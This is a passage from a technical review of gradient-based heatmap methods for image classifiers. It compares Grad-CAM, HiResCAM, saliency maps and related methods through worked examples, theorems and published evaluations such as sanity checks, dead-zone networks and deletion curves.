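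The gradient for the second feature map is 3 in the top left cell and 0 in the other three, so Grad-CAM's weight for this feature map is the average, 3/4 = 0.75. The bottom right cell has an activation of 1, so Grad-CAM gives it a value of 0.75, even though changing that activation can't change the score.

HiResCAM keeps the separate gradients:

$$H_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

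This gives 6 in the top left cell and 0 everywhere else. The saliency map is also dark outside the top left patch, because the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel there is 0.

| Patch | $A^2$ | Gradient for $A^2$ | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

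After rescaling for display, the bottom right patch is half as bright as the top left patch. A viewer would reasonably conclude that the network used both edges.

Averaging can also make evidence disappear. Suppose the linear layer has a second weight of −3 on the bottom right cell. The score is 6 − 3 = 3, and the gradients of 3 and −3 average to zero. Grad-CAM's map is then blank, while HiResCAM gives 6 and −3. Draelos and Carin say both faults occur because each feature map's contribution to a Grad-CAM map must have the same pattern as the feature map itself, or that pattern with every sign reversed. The gradients therefore can't strengthen one cell of a feature map and weaken another.

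### What HiResCAM guarantees

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for any network in which one fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. In such a network, the class score is

$$S = b + \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w^k_{ij} A^k_{ij}$$

Every cell of every feature map has its own weight $w^k_{ij}$, and $b$ is a constant. The gradient of the score with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is simply $w^k_{ij}$. Putting this into the definition of HiResCAM gives

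$$H_{ij} = \sum_k w^k_{ij} A^k_{ij}$$

which is the inner sum in the formula for the score. The HiResCAM values therefore add up to $S - b$, and a cell has a positive value exactly when it raises the score. Grad-CAM replaces the separate weights with their average, so its values generally don't add up to anything in the calculation. In the example above they add up to 2.25, although the score is 6.

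Draelos and Carin measured how far each map was from the cells' true contributions in trained networks. They used variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling, because Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would agree if the networks had it. For aeroplanes, Grad-CAM's distance was 3.03 in the ResNet variant and 2.80 in the DenseNet variant. For potted plants, it was 0.64 and 0.70. HiResCAM's distance was always 0, as the proof guarantees.

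The proof doesn't extend to networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. Draelos and Carin write that neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has a guarantee for these networks, and that they know of no gradient-based method with a guarantee for every network. One reason is saturation. If the layers after an activation $a$ compute $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a)$, and $a$ is 2, the gradient is zero, so HiResCAM assigns the cell zero even though the score depends on it. This can't happen when a single linear layer connects the activations to the score, because the score never levels off as an activation grows.

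Even where the proof holds, it covers only the last layer. It shows which cells raise the score but not which pixels made those cells active, and each cell draws on a large area of the photograph. The earlier convolutional layers may contain any amount of saturation.

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) gives another argument for HiResCAM but also partly defends averaging. Cai treats the cells of the grid as players in a game whose joint result is the class score. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the score among the cells by giving each one its average contribution over all the orders in which they could join. When Cai approximates the score with a linear function, each cell's Shapley value equals its HiResCAM value. Grad-CAM loses this property unless the gradients within each feature map are equal. Cai accepts this because gradients can be noisy or close to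 zero, while activations reliably preserve the layout of the image.

This suggests that averaging will give steadier maps, but doesn't prove that they will be more accurate. The gradients in the 4 × 4 example contain no noise, and averaging them still marks a patch that has no effect. Cai also proposes a second-order correction, which takes one more backward pass. It doesn't fix the kind of saturation described here, because a function made of straight pieces has no curvature for a second-order term to measure.

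### Grad-CAM on a network that cannot see half the image

The 4 × 4 example uses weights chosen to expose the flaw. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) prove a more general result for random weights in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. Their network has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, followed by a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer. They set to zero every weight that connects the linear layer to the bottom half of the pooled feature maps, so the score can't depend on that half. They draw the filter values and the remaining weights independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$.

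Theorem 1 concerns the Grad-CAM value $L_{ij}$ in any cell, averaged over all such random networks. If there are more than 20 filters, then

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{ij}] \;\ge\; \frac{V - 20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m \rVert_2$$

Here $h \times w$ is the size of a feature map before pooling and $h' \times w'$ is its size afterwards. The cell covers the image patch $m$, and $\lVert m \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the patch's squared pixel values.

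The right-hand side is positive for every patch that isn't completely black, and it is larger for brighter patches. It doesn't depend on whether the cell is in the half connected to the linear layer. An accurate map would be zero throughout the disconnected part. HiResCAM's map is zero there because the gradients are zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that several other variants of Grad-CAM also apply one weight to a whole feature map, so they can have the same problem.

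The theorem shows only that Grad-CAM does not reliably keep cells in the disconnected half dark. The random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the weighted sum of the feature maps averages to zero in every cell. The average becomes positive only because Grad-CAM's final ReLU sets negative sums to zero. In any one random network, a given cell in the disconnected half is about as likely to be dark as bright.

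The theorem also assumes a single linear layer and random weights. Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend the single layer by pointing out that this design has been dominant since ResNet. But ResNets apply global average pooling before that layer, which gives all cells of a feature map the same weight, so nobody could disconnect half of the cells as the theorem requires. They defend the random weights by noting that some networks stay close to their initial weights during training, and they also found positive values in the unseen area of a network they had trained.

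### Changing the scores without changing the probabilities

Another problem affects both maps, because both start from the class score before softmax. Softmax turns the score $S_c$ of class $c$ into the probability

$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Adding the same amount $g$ to every score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by $e^g$, so the probabilities stay the same. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that $g$ can be any function of the image. The gradient of every class score then changes by the gradient of $g$, but the network classifies every image as before.

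The pooled version of the 4 × 4 network gives an extreme case. For the example image, its first class (edges) scores 0.75 and its second class (brightness) scores 2.25, so the first class has a probability of about 18%. Subtracting the first class's score from both scores leaves this probability unchanged. The first score becomes 0 for every image, and the second becomes 1.5 for the example image. But the gradient of a constant is zero, so the saliency map and the Grad-CAM map for the first class are now both blank.

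In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) confirmed the effect in VGG19, a full-sized network. Adding the same amount to every class score moved the area that Grad-CAM highlighted but left the probabilities unchanged.

Ordinary networks don't necessarily contain a large shared term, but nothing in normal training prevents it. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) points out that training doesn't constrain a shift common to all the scores, because softmax removes it before the network's error is calculated.

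Srinivas and Fleuret ask why gradients look so orderly when training constrains them so little. They hypothesize that a class score also roughly measures how typical an image is of its class. To test this, they trained ResNets on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and added training terms that strengthened or weakened this second role. They then replaced the pixels that had the smallest gradients with an average value and recorded the accuracy. Gradients from the strengthened network identified unimportant pixels better, even when used to explain the ordinary network. The strengthened network was less accurate, at 72.20% compared with 78.01%.

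If the hypothesis is right, a saliency map may partly show what makes an image look like a typical greyhound rather than what separates a greyhound from a whippet. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend against using the gradients of class scores to explain classifiers.

An obvious alternative is to take the gradient of the probability. Let $E_c$ be the Grad-CAM map for class $c$ before its ReLU. Cai shows that the map for the probability is

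$$E^{\mathrm{prob}}_c = p_c \sum_{k \ne c} p_k\,(E_c - E_k)$$

A shared shift adds the same map to $E_c$ and $E_k$, so it cancels in the difference. The subtraction also removes regions that support other classes more. In the 4 × 4 example, the map for the second class's score is positive in all four patches, but the map for its probability is positive only in the top right and bottom left, because the other two patches support the first class more. Cai found a similar change in a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog, where Grad-CAM for the "tiger cat" score also marked the dog but Grad-CAM for the probability didn't.

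However, the map fades when the network is very confident. If $p_c$ is almost 1, all the other probabilities are almost 0, and so is every term in the sum. In one of Cai's examples, ResNet-18 gave "axolotl" a probability within $10^{-15}$ of 1, and the map for the probability failed to mark the animal. Cai prevents the fading by adding the class score to the logarithm of the probability before taking the gradient, but this brings back the dependence on a shared shift. The difference between two class scores, such as "greyhound" minus "whippet", avoids both problems, though the map then explains only the choice between those two classes.

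Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, found Grad-CAM implementations that use the probability, although the original method uses the score. This choice can affect comparisons between methods. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), activation maps tended to do better with probabilities, and methods like Integrated Gradients tended to do better with scores. For plain gradients, neither probabilities nor scores were consistently better.

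Using probabilities doesn't remove every difficulty either. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a small, rapid oscillation to a function can change its gradient a great deal. For example, adding $0.001 \sin(1000x)$ changes the function's value by at most 0.001 but can change its gradient by as much as 1. Two networks with almost identical outputs can therefore have quite different saliency maps.

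### Which methods the impossibility theorems cover

The theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues apply to heatmap methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the reference. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the value it gives a feature depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which divides the output among the input features by their Shapley values.

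Suppose someone uses such a method to decide how the output responds when one feature changes near a given input, for instance whether it rises or stays the same. Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly switching to the second, each taken for the least favourable model. For any class of models flexible enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

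$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin does equally well.

The case of a single feature shows why. Completeness forces the value to be $f(x) - f(x')$, whatever the function does between $x'$ and $x$. With a reference of 0, the saturated function from earlier gets a value of 1 at $x = 2$. So does a function that climbs from 0 to 3 at $x = 1.5$, then falls steeply through 1 at $x = 2$. Raising $x$ slightly from 2 has no effect on the first function and lowers the second, but a complete method gives both the same value. The general proof similarly keeps the model fixed near the input and changes it further away until the method gives any desired value.

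The theorem doesn't cover saliency maps or Grad-CAM maps, because neither is complete. The saliency map gives 0 for the saturated function, where completeness requires 1, and the earlier Grad-CAM map totaled 2.25 for a score of 6. HiResCAM is complete with respect to the activations when a single linear layer follows them. But the calculation from activations to score is then linear, and Bilodeau and colleagues exclude this case because most methods describe a linear model correctly.

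The theorem is therefore a reason for caution about Integrated Gradients, the usual remedy for saturation. Integrated Gradients includes the model's behaviour far from the photograph, so it loses the gradient's reliability for very small changes.

Maps that the theorem doesn't cover can also be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether several methods could predict how an image classifier's output responds when one pixel changes by up to 10% of its range. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did about as badly as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, all close to random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest answering such questions directly, by running the model many times on altered inputs.

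*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This matters for photographs because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. The proof assumes only that equally good models can depend on different features. A faithful ranking has to differ between such models, so retraining a network may change the ranking of pixels without making the network any better or worse.

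*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that values for single features can fail even for very simple functions with only one group of correlated features, and that values for whole groups can succeed. An activation map also gives one value to each block of pixels, but its grid fixes those blocks in advance, regardless of where the correlated pixels are. The positive result for groups therefore doesn't automatically apply to Grad-CAM.

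## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Nobody knows what a correct heatmap would look like for an ordinary network and photograph. Researchers therefore alter the network or its data so that they know part of the answer in advance. A network's heatmaps should change if they destroy what it learned in training. If they cut every connection between one part of the image and the class score, the heatmap should be dark there.

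### Random weights and shuffled labels

The simplest alteration replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did this in stages to Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They started with the final layer, which computes the class scores, and worked down to the first layer in 17 steps, comparing the new heatmap with the trained network's after each step. A network with only random weights can't recognise anything, so a heatmap that stays the same through all 17 steps contains no information about what the network had learned.

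Saliency maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed nearly the same in every network and dataset that Adebayo and colleagues tried. For a network that estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones, the Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the one produced with random weights. Guided Grad-CAM fails this test even though Grad-CAM passes, presumably because all of Guided Grad-CAM's fine detail comes from Guided Backpropagation.

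A random network can produce a plausible picture partly because gradients pick up edges. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are on. Across a plain wall this pattern stays the same, so the gradient is constant, but the pattern changes at the edge of a door. The gradient will therefore show edges whether or not the filter is trained. This argument applies to plain gradients too, so it doesn't explain why only Guided Backpropagation fails in deep networks. To explain that, Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

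In their second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes) with randomly assigned labels. The networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training images, which they could do only by memorising them, and did no better than chance on new ones. Saliency maps from these networks differed substantially from those of normally trained networks, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly but still covered most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have accepted them. This evidence is narrower than that from random weights because it comes only from small networks and very simple pictures.

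Whether a method passes also depends on how one measures the similarity of two maps. One measure was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images window by window. The SSIM between Grad-CAM's original and new maps stayed high as more of Inception v3 was randomized, and was similar to the scores of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Adebayo and colleagues still count Grad-CAM as passing. The smoothness of Grad-CAM maps probably accounts for some of the high SSIM. The windows were 5 pixels wide, and an enlarged Grad-CAM map barely varies over 5 pixels, so two maps can match in many windows even if their blobs have different shapes. Some similarity is also legitimate in the first steps, because when only the final layer is random, Grad-CAM still combines the trained feature maps of the last convolutional layer, but with new weights.

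Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients also gave conflicting results. The rank correlation between the values before and after randomisation fell to zero almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers. But when they ignored the signs of the values, much of the similarity remained, and they could still make out the shape of a bird after randomising several blocks. Someone looking only at the map's brightness would not notice that the network had lost its training.

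### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images may have determined the result. An MNIST image contains only a white digit on a black background. A correct heatmap for a trained network marks the digit, but a heatmap for a random network may mark it too, because random filters also respond to the strokes. So similar maps are not evidence against the method. ImageNet photographs could cause a similar problem, since most have a single object near the centre.

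Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to use something other than the most obvious object. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from cut ones. Guided Backpropagation maps for this network clearly differed from those for a random network. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits, then trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit, both to 99% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both marked the object needed for the task.

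Another version of the experiment used photographs, pairing a picture from one group of five ImageNet classes with a picture from another group of five. The label always came from the first group. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. When applied to this network, both methods marked only the espresso in a pair showing an espresso next to a baboon. They marked both pictures when applied to a network with random weights or one trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

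These results show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to training, but they consist mostly of example images, and Yona and Greenfeld did not test Grad-CAM. The results also do not overturn the original finding that Guided Backpropagation produces nearly the same picture for an ordinary ImageNet classifier as for an untrained network. Even a correct picture from such a classifier therefore gives no information about what the network learned.

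A different objection concerns methods that multiply the gradient by the input. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran Integrated Gradients with and without this multiplication on an Inception network as they randomised its layers. Without it, the maps looked random from the third randomised layer on, and their structural similarity (SSIM) to the original map was about half as high. The outline that survives in the ordinary version therefore comes largely from the photograph, which is unaffected by randomising the weights. In a language model that classified sentences as positive or negative, both versions changed when the weights were randomised. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplication.

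Grad-CAM also multiplies a gradient, but by activations that the network computes. Once the randomisation reaches the convolutional layers, these activations change along with the gradient. This may be why Grad-CAM maps visibly changed in the original test while Gradient times Input maps still showed the bird.

Passing both tests is weak evidence, because a program that converted a network's weights into a pattern of random dots would also pass. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the tests may be too weak to distinguish between the many existing methods. To find out whether a heatmap marks the right places, researchers need networks where they know some places are wrong.

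### A network that ignores the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved their theorem about Grad-CAM for random weights, but they also built a trained network with a dead zone, an area of the image that can't affect the score. They removed the last pooling step from VGG-16, which left feature maps of 14 × 14 cells. They then fixed all the weights between the lower nine rows of cells and the first fully connected layer at zero. The upper five rows also depend on pixels some way below them, so the dead zone is smaller than the area those nine rows cover. It covers the lowest 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image.

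The masked network still classified well after training on ImageNet. The correct class was among its five highest scores for 87.0% of the validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the mask. Its top choice was correct for 66.5%, compared with 71.5%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell only slightly because the objects in ImageNet photographs are mostly near the centre.

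The two test sets contain 100 images each, and every image shows two animals of the same kind, one in the dead zone and one above it. Each image in the first set joins strips from two ImageNet photographs. For the second set, the image generator DALL·E 3 drew one animal on top of another. The animal in the dead zone could therefore activate the feature maps, but that activation could not affect the score.

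For each heatmap, Taimeskhanov and colleagues took the square root of the sum of squared values in the dead zone and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. The score is 0 if the map is dark throughout the dead zone, and about 49 out of 100 if the map is uniform, because the dead zone covers 24% of the map and √0.24 is about 0.49.

| Activation map | Joined photographs | Generated images |
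|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| AblationCAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGradCAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

A map that scores 22.7 has only about 5% of its squared values in the dead zone, so these figures are not shares of the map's total. The error varied a lot between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 for Grad-CAM on the joined photographs. So Grad-CAM put most of its emphasis on the part of the image that mattered, but often marked the other animal too.

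The gradient doesn't seem to be the cause of Grad-CAM's poor result. ScoreCAM and AblationCAM don't use it, and they did only slightly better. They get their weights by running the network again, with most of the image masked or with one feature map removed. Like Grad-CAM, they give each feature map a single weight. HiResCAM gives each cell its own weight, and the weights in the masked rows are zero.

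HiResCAM's perfect score therefore follows from the design of the experiment, and it doesn't reflect an error in the other direction. The masked cells cover more of the image than the dead zone does, so HiResCAM leaves the lower 61% of the image dark. About 37% of the image is in this dark area but above the dead zone, and pixels there can affect the model's score through cells higher up. A saliency map would handle this boundary better, because its values are exactly zero in the dead zone and can be positive anywhere above it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues didn't include one in their comparison.

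The same limitation applies to the distances Draelos and Carin measured between each map and the cells' true contributions. HiResCAM's distance is provably zero, so the experiment could only measure the size of Grad-CAM's error. That error was four to five times as large for aeroplanes as for potted plants, so a user can't apply one standard correction to Grad-CAM maps.

### Every method at the same layer

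Most comparisons of saliency maps with Grad-CAM change both the layer and the formula. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) separated the two by running every method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer. It ran pixel methods at a later layer by treating everything before that layer as preprocessing and explaining only the rest of the network. It tested seven networks, with VGG19 and ResNet-152 as the main examples. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) had reached the same findings with VGG11 and ResNet-18.

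Their first test uses a grid of 2 × 2 photographs from four different classes. They chose only photographs that the network had classified on their own with a confidence of at least 99%. For one of the four classes, they computed a heatmap of the whole grid and added up its positive values. If $A^+(p)$ is the positive part of the value at pixel $p$, the localisation score for photograph $x_i$ is

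$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} \sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}$$

A map confined to the right photograph scores 1, and an even map scores 0.25. Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 heatmaps for each method.

At the pixels, the positive values of plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation, Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients were almost as likely to fall outside the target photograph as inside it. At the last convolutional layer, Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients found the target photograph about as well as Grad-CAM. The noise in these two methods therefore comes from the backward pass between that layer and the pixels, rather than from their formulas.

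Using a later layer is not enough without multiplying the gradient by the activations. In VGG19, the plain gradient at the last convolutional layer was very noisy and only slightly concentrated on the target. The max pooling after this layer gave it a checkerboard pattern. In networks with a pooled head, the gradient is uniform, so each photograph in the grid gets a quarter of it.

| Method | At the input pixels | At the last convolutional layer |
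|---|---|---|
| Gradient alone | Nearly even across the grid, noisy | Slightly concentrated on the target in VGG19, exactly even with a pooled head |
| Gradient times the values at that layer | Nearly even across the grid, noisy | Concentrated on the target, about as well as Grad-CAM |
| Grad-CAM | Less concentrated on the target than an even map | Concentrated on the target |

These results cover all four combinations of layer and multiplication. Finding the right photograph requires both using a late layer and multiplying the gradient by the activations there, as an activation map does.

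The agreement between Grad-CAM and Gradient times Input at the last layer is more informative for VGG19 than for ResNet-152. ResNet-152's pooled head guarantees that the two methods give the same map there. VGG19 has several fully connected layers, so the maps could have differed, and its results therefore show that averaging does little harm on these grids. Rao and colleagues also found that the last-layer localisation scores of Grad-CAM, Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients were strongly correlated in VGG11, meaning that the methods tended to succeed and fail on the same images.

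### Grad-CAM at early layers

In all seven networks, Grad-CAM localised poorly at every depth except near the last convolutional layer, whereas Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients lost accuracy gradually towards the input. At the input, Grad-CAM's median score was below 0.25, the score of an even map. Rao and colleagues report that these maps mark edges in all four photographs, whatever the class.

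Grad-CAM's formula explains much of this. At the pixels, Grad-CAM has only three "feature maps", the red, green and blue values of the photograph, and gives each one a single weight. The result is at most a weighted mixture of the three colours, which looks like the photograph itself and can't single out one corner of the grid. A late layer has hundreds of feature maps, some of which respond mainly to the target, so one weight per map can be enough to locate it.

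LayerCAM, a variant that doesn't average the gradient, avoided the collapse. At the input, its maps were weak and noisy, like those of Gradient times Input. The choice at early layers is therefore between a noisy map and one that doesn't depend on the class.

### Grids with disconnected parts

A low score on an ordinary grid doesn't prove that a heatmap is wrong, because the network processes the whole grid and may respond to all of it. One grid included photographs of two dogs of different breeds. The network had classified each photograph correctly on its own, but in the grid the second dog affected the score for the first dog's breed. A map that marked both dogs was probably right, but it gets a low localisation score.

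Rao and colleagues removed this uncertainty in a second test, called DiFull. They passed each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gave each one its own copy of the final layers. Each class score then depends on only one photograph, so any positive value outside that photograph must be an error. They also placed two photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right corners. A method that only detects features of the class will mark both, although only one can affect the score.

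At the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM marked both corners and did worse than on the ordinary grids. Averaging caused this, as it did in the 4 × 4 network whose score depended only on the top left patch. The methods that don't average, including plain gradients, Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients and LayerCAM, were almost perfect at all three layers. Their few errors came from enlarging the map across the boundary between two photographs.

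The near-perfect scores are weak evidence that these methods are faithful. A disconnected photograph has a gradient of exactly zero, so the methods could hardly fail. The score also doesn't depend on which parts of the target photograph the map highlights, so random dots there would score perfectly. Rao and colleagues therefore treat a high score as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful method.

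The cut connections are also unusual. In an ordinary ResNet, with its pooled head, two dogs of the same breed in one photograph both contribute to the score, and Grad-CAM correctly marks both. The fault matters for networks whose final layers treat locations differently, such as VGG. Rao and colleagues give the example of networks that learn to use one fixed part of the image, for which Grad-CAM could mark matching features anywhere. They got very similar results in a less artificial version of the test, in which the convolutional layers process the whole grid and only the final layers are separate.

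A high score on the ordinary grids can also mislead. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that alter the backward pass in other ways, scored highest overall and did well even at the pixels. But this depended on a setting that gives extra weight to positive contributions, and with little or no extra weight, LRP did badly at the pixels. Rao and colleagues think the successful versions largely carry the last layer's pattern back to the image and neglect negative contributions along the way. They also built a network that computed the same outputs as one of the disconnected networks, yet LRP put nearly all its emphasis on the disconnected photographs.

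### Blurring a pixel map

If noise is the weakness of the pixel methods, blurring might remove it. Rao and colleagues blurred the maps from Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input, which takes no further passes through the network. With a blurring window 257 pixels wide on a 448 × 448 pixel grid, Integrated Gradients at the input located the target photograph better than Grad-CAM at the last layer.

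The blurred maps also tended to score well on the same images as Grad-CAM. The table gives the rank correlation between Grad-CAM's localisation scores and those of the two pixel methods, before and after blurring with a 129-pixel window.

| Network | Integrated Gradients, before | Integrated Gradients, after | Gradient times Input, before | Gradient times Input, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
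| ResNet-152 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Blurring helped Gradient times Input in VGG19 but hardly at all in ResNet-152. The likely reason is batch normalization, which ResNet-152 has and VGG19 doesn't. It centres the activations on zero, which makes the sign of each contribution nearly arbitrary. When Rao and colleagues tested a VGG19 with batch normalization, blurring didn't consistently help there either.

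These maps keep the signs of their values, so blurring lets positive and negative values in the same area cancel. In one example with a dog and a wolf, the unblurred map marked both animals, while the blurred map was positive only on the dog. A saliency map has no negative values, so nothing can cancel, and blurring it would only show where the gradients are large. Although blurring improves the signed maps, spreading each value over dozens of pixels removes the detail that was the reason for choosing a pixel map.

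### The dog in the "airliner"

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on an adversarial image, a photograph with small changes designed to make a network misclassify it. The photograph showed a dog and a cat, but VGG-16 classified the altered version as "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999 and gave "boxer", the dog's class, a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰. Grad-CAM's map for "boxer" still marked the dog, which the researchers took as a sign that Grad-CAM is fairly robust to adversarial changes.

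The result is less remarkable than the tiny probability makes it look. Grad-CAM starts from the class score before softmax, and a ratio of about 10²⁰ between two probabilities corresponds to a difference of about 46 between their scores. Subtracting a constant 46 from the "boxer" score would produce such a ratio without changing any gradient, so the Grad-CAM map would be identical. An adversarial change does more than subtract a constant, but the example shows that the probability alone can't tell us what the map should look like.

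Two later steps also help preserve the picture. Grad-CAM's final ReLU removes negative values, so if the changes had created strong evidence against "boxer", the map would not show it. Rescaling then hides any overall loss of strength, so the displayed map would look the same even if every positive value had fallen to a thousandth of what it was.

Some information survives these steps. The map shows that feature maps with a positive weight for "boxer" were still active on the dog, so the adversarial changes had not erased the dog from the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM can therefore help locate an object even when the network misclassifies the image. This doesn't make the map robust as an explanation, because the network predicted "airliner" and the "boxer" map explains a class to which the network assigned almost no probability.

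Imperceptible changes to an image can also change its heatmap without changing the predicted label, as earlier work cited by Taimeskhanov and colleagues found. A fairer test of robustness would show the "boxer" maps from before and after the attack on the same scale, including their negative values, next to the map for "airliner".

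## Measurements on ordinary trained networks: removing pixels and comparing with outlined objects

Cutting a network's connections or scrambling its weights reveals part of the correct heatmap, but people mostly use heatmaps on unaltered networks. To test heatmaps on these networks, researchers either remove the pixels that a heatmap marks as important and record how the network's output changes, or compare the heatmap with outlines that people have drawn around the object. Removing pixels tests faithfulness, though the result depends heavily on the removal method. Comparing the heatmap with an outline tests whether it finds the object, which the network may not have used.

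### Deletion and insertion curves

To make a deletion curve, the tester starts with the whole photograph and ranks its pixels by their value in the heatmap. The tester then replaces the pixels in batches, highest-ranked first, with a fill value such as black, and runs the network after each batch until none of the photograph remains. The curve plots the score against the share of pixels removed. If the heatmap is faithful, the score should fall early, so a small area under the curve is good.

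An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. The class score should rise early, so a larger area under the curve is better. Most studies plot the class probability instead of the score.

We can draw both curves for the 4 × 4 network from the worked example. Its edge class scores 0.75 on the example image. Grad-CAM gives its highest value to the top left patch, so we remove that patch's four pixels first, then the four in the bottom right patch. The saliency map has its four highest values in the right columns of these two patches, so we remove those pixels first, then the left columns. The other two patches tie in both maps, so we can remove the top right one before the bottom left one in each case.

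| Pixels removed | Grad-CAM, black fill | Saliency map, black fill | Grad-CAM, white fill | Saliency map, white fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −1.25 | −2.50 |
| 8 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −2.75 | −2.75 |
| 12 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −3.25 | −3.25 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | −4.00 | −4.00 |
| Average height of the curve | −0.22 | 0.03 | −2.22 | −2.53 |

Grad-CAM does better when removed pixels are filled with black, because the four strongest pixels of the saliency map are already black and filling them changes nothing. White fill erases both of the edges that raise the score by turning those four pixels white, so the saliency map does better.

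The ranking also reverses in the insertion test when only the fill colour changes. Restoring four pixels to a black image gives a score of 1.0 for Grad-CAM and 0 for the saliency map. Restoring four pixels to a white image gives −2.0 for Grad-CAM and 0 for the saliency map. Photographs rarely match the fill colour as exactly as this example does, but X-rays and other scans often have large black areas.

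### The fill value

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) measured how much the fill value matters for a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and calculates how much each patch should draw on the others, a step called attention. The test set had 116 scans.

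They removed patches in steps of 5%, using four methods. The first two filled the patches with "black" or "white" values far outside the range of intensities in the test scans. The third used the lowest intensity in the scan being tested. The fourth blocked the patches from the attention calculation, which removed them from the network's computation. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

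| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity in the scan | Blocked from attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black fill, the three orders were almost indistinguishable, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than a random order. All the areas in this column are close to a third, which is always the average probability across three classes. Black patches seem to ruin the prediction wherever they are. When the researchers blocked patches from attention instead, both heatmaps did clearly better than a random order, and the 95% confidence intervals of the three areas didn't overlap.

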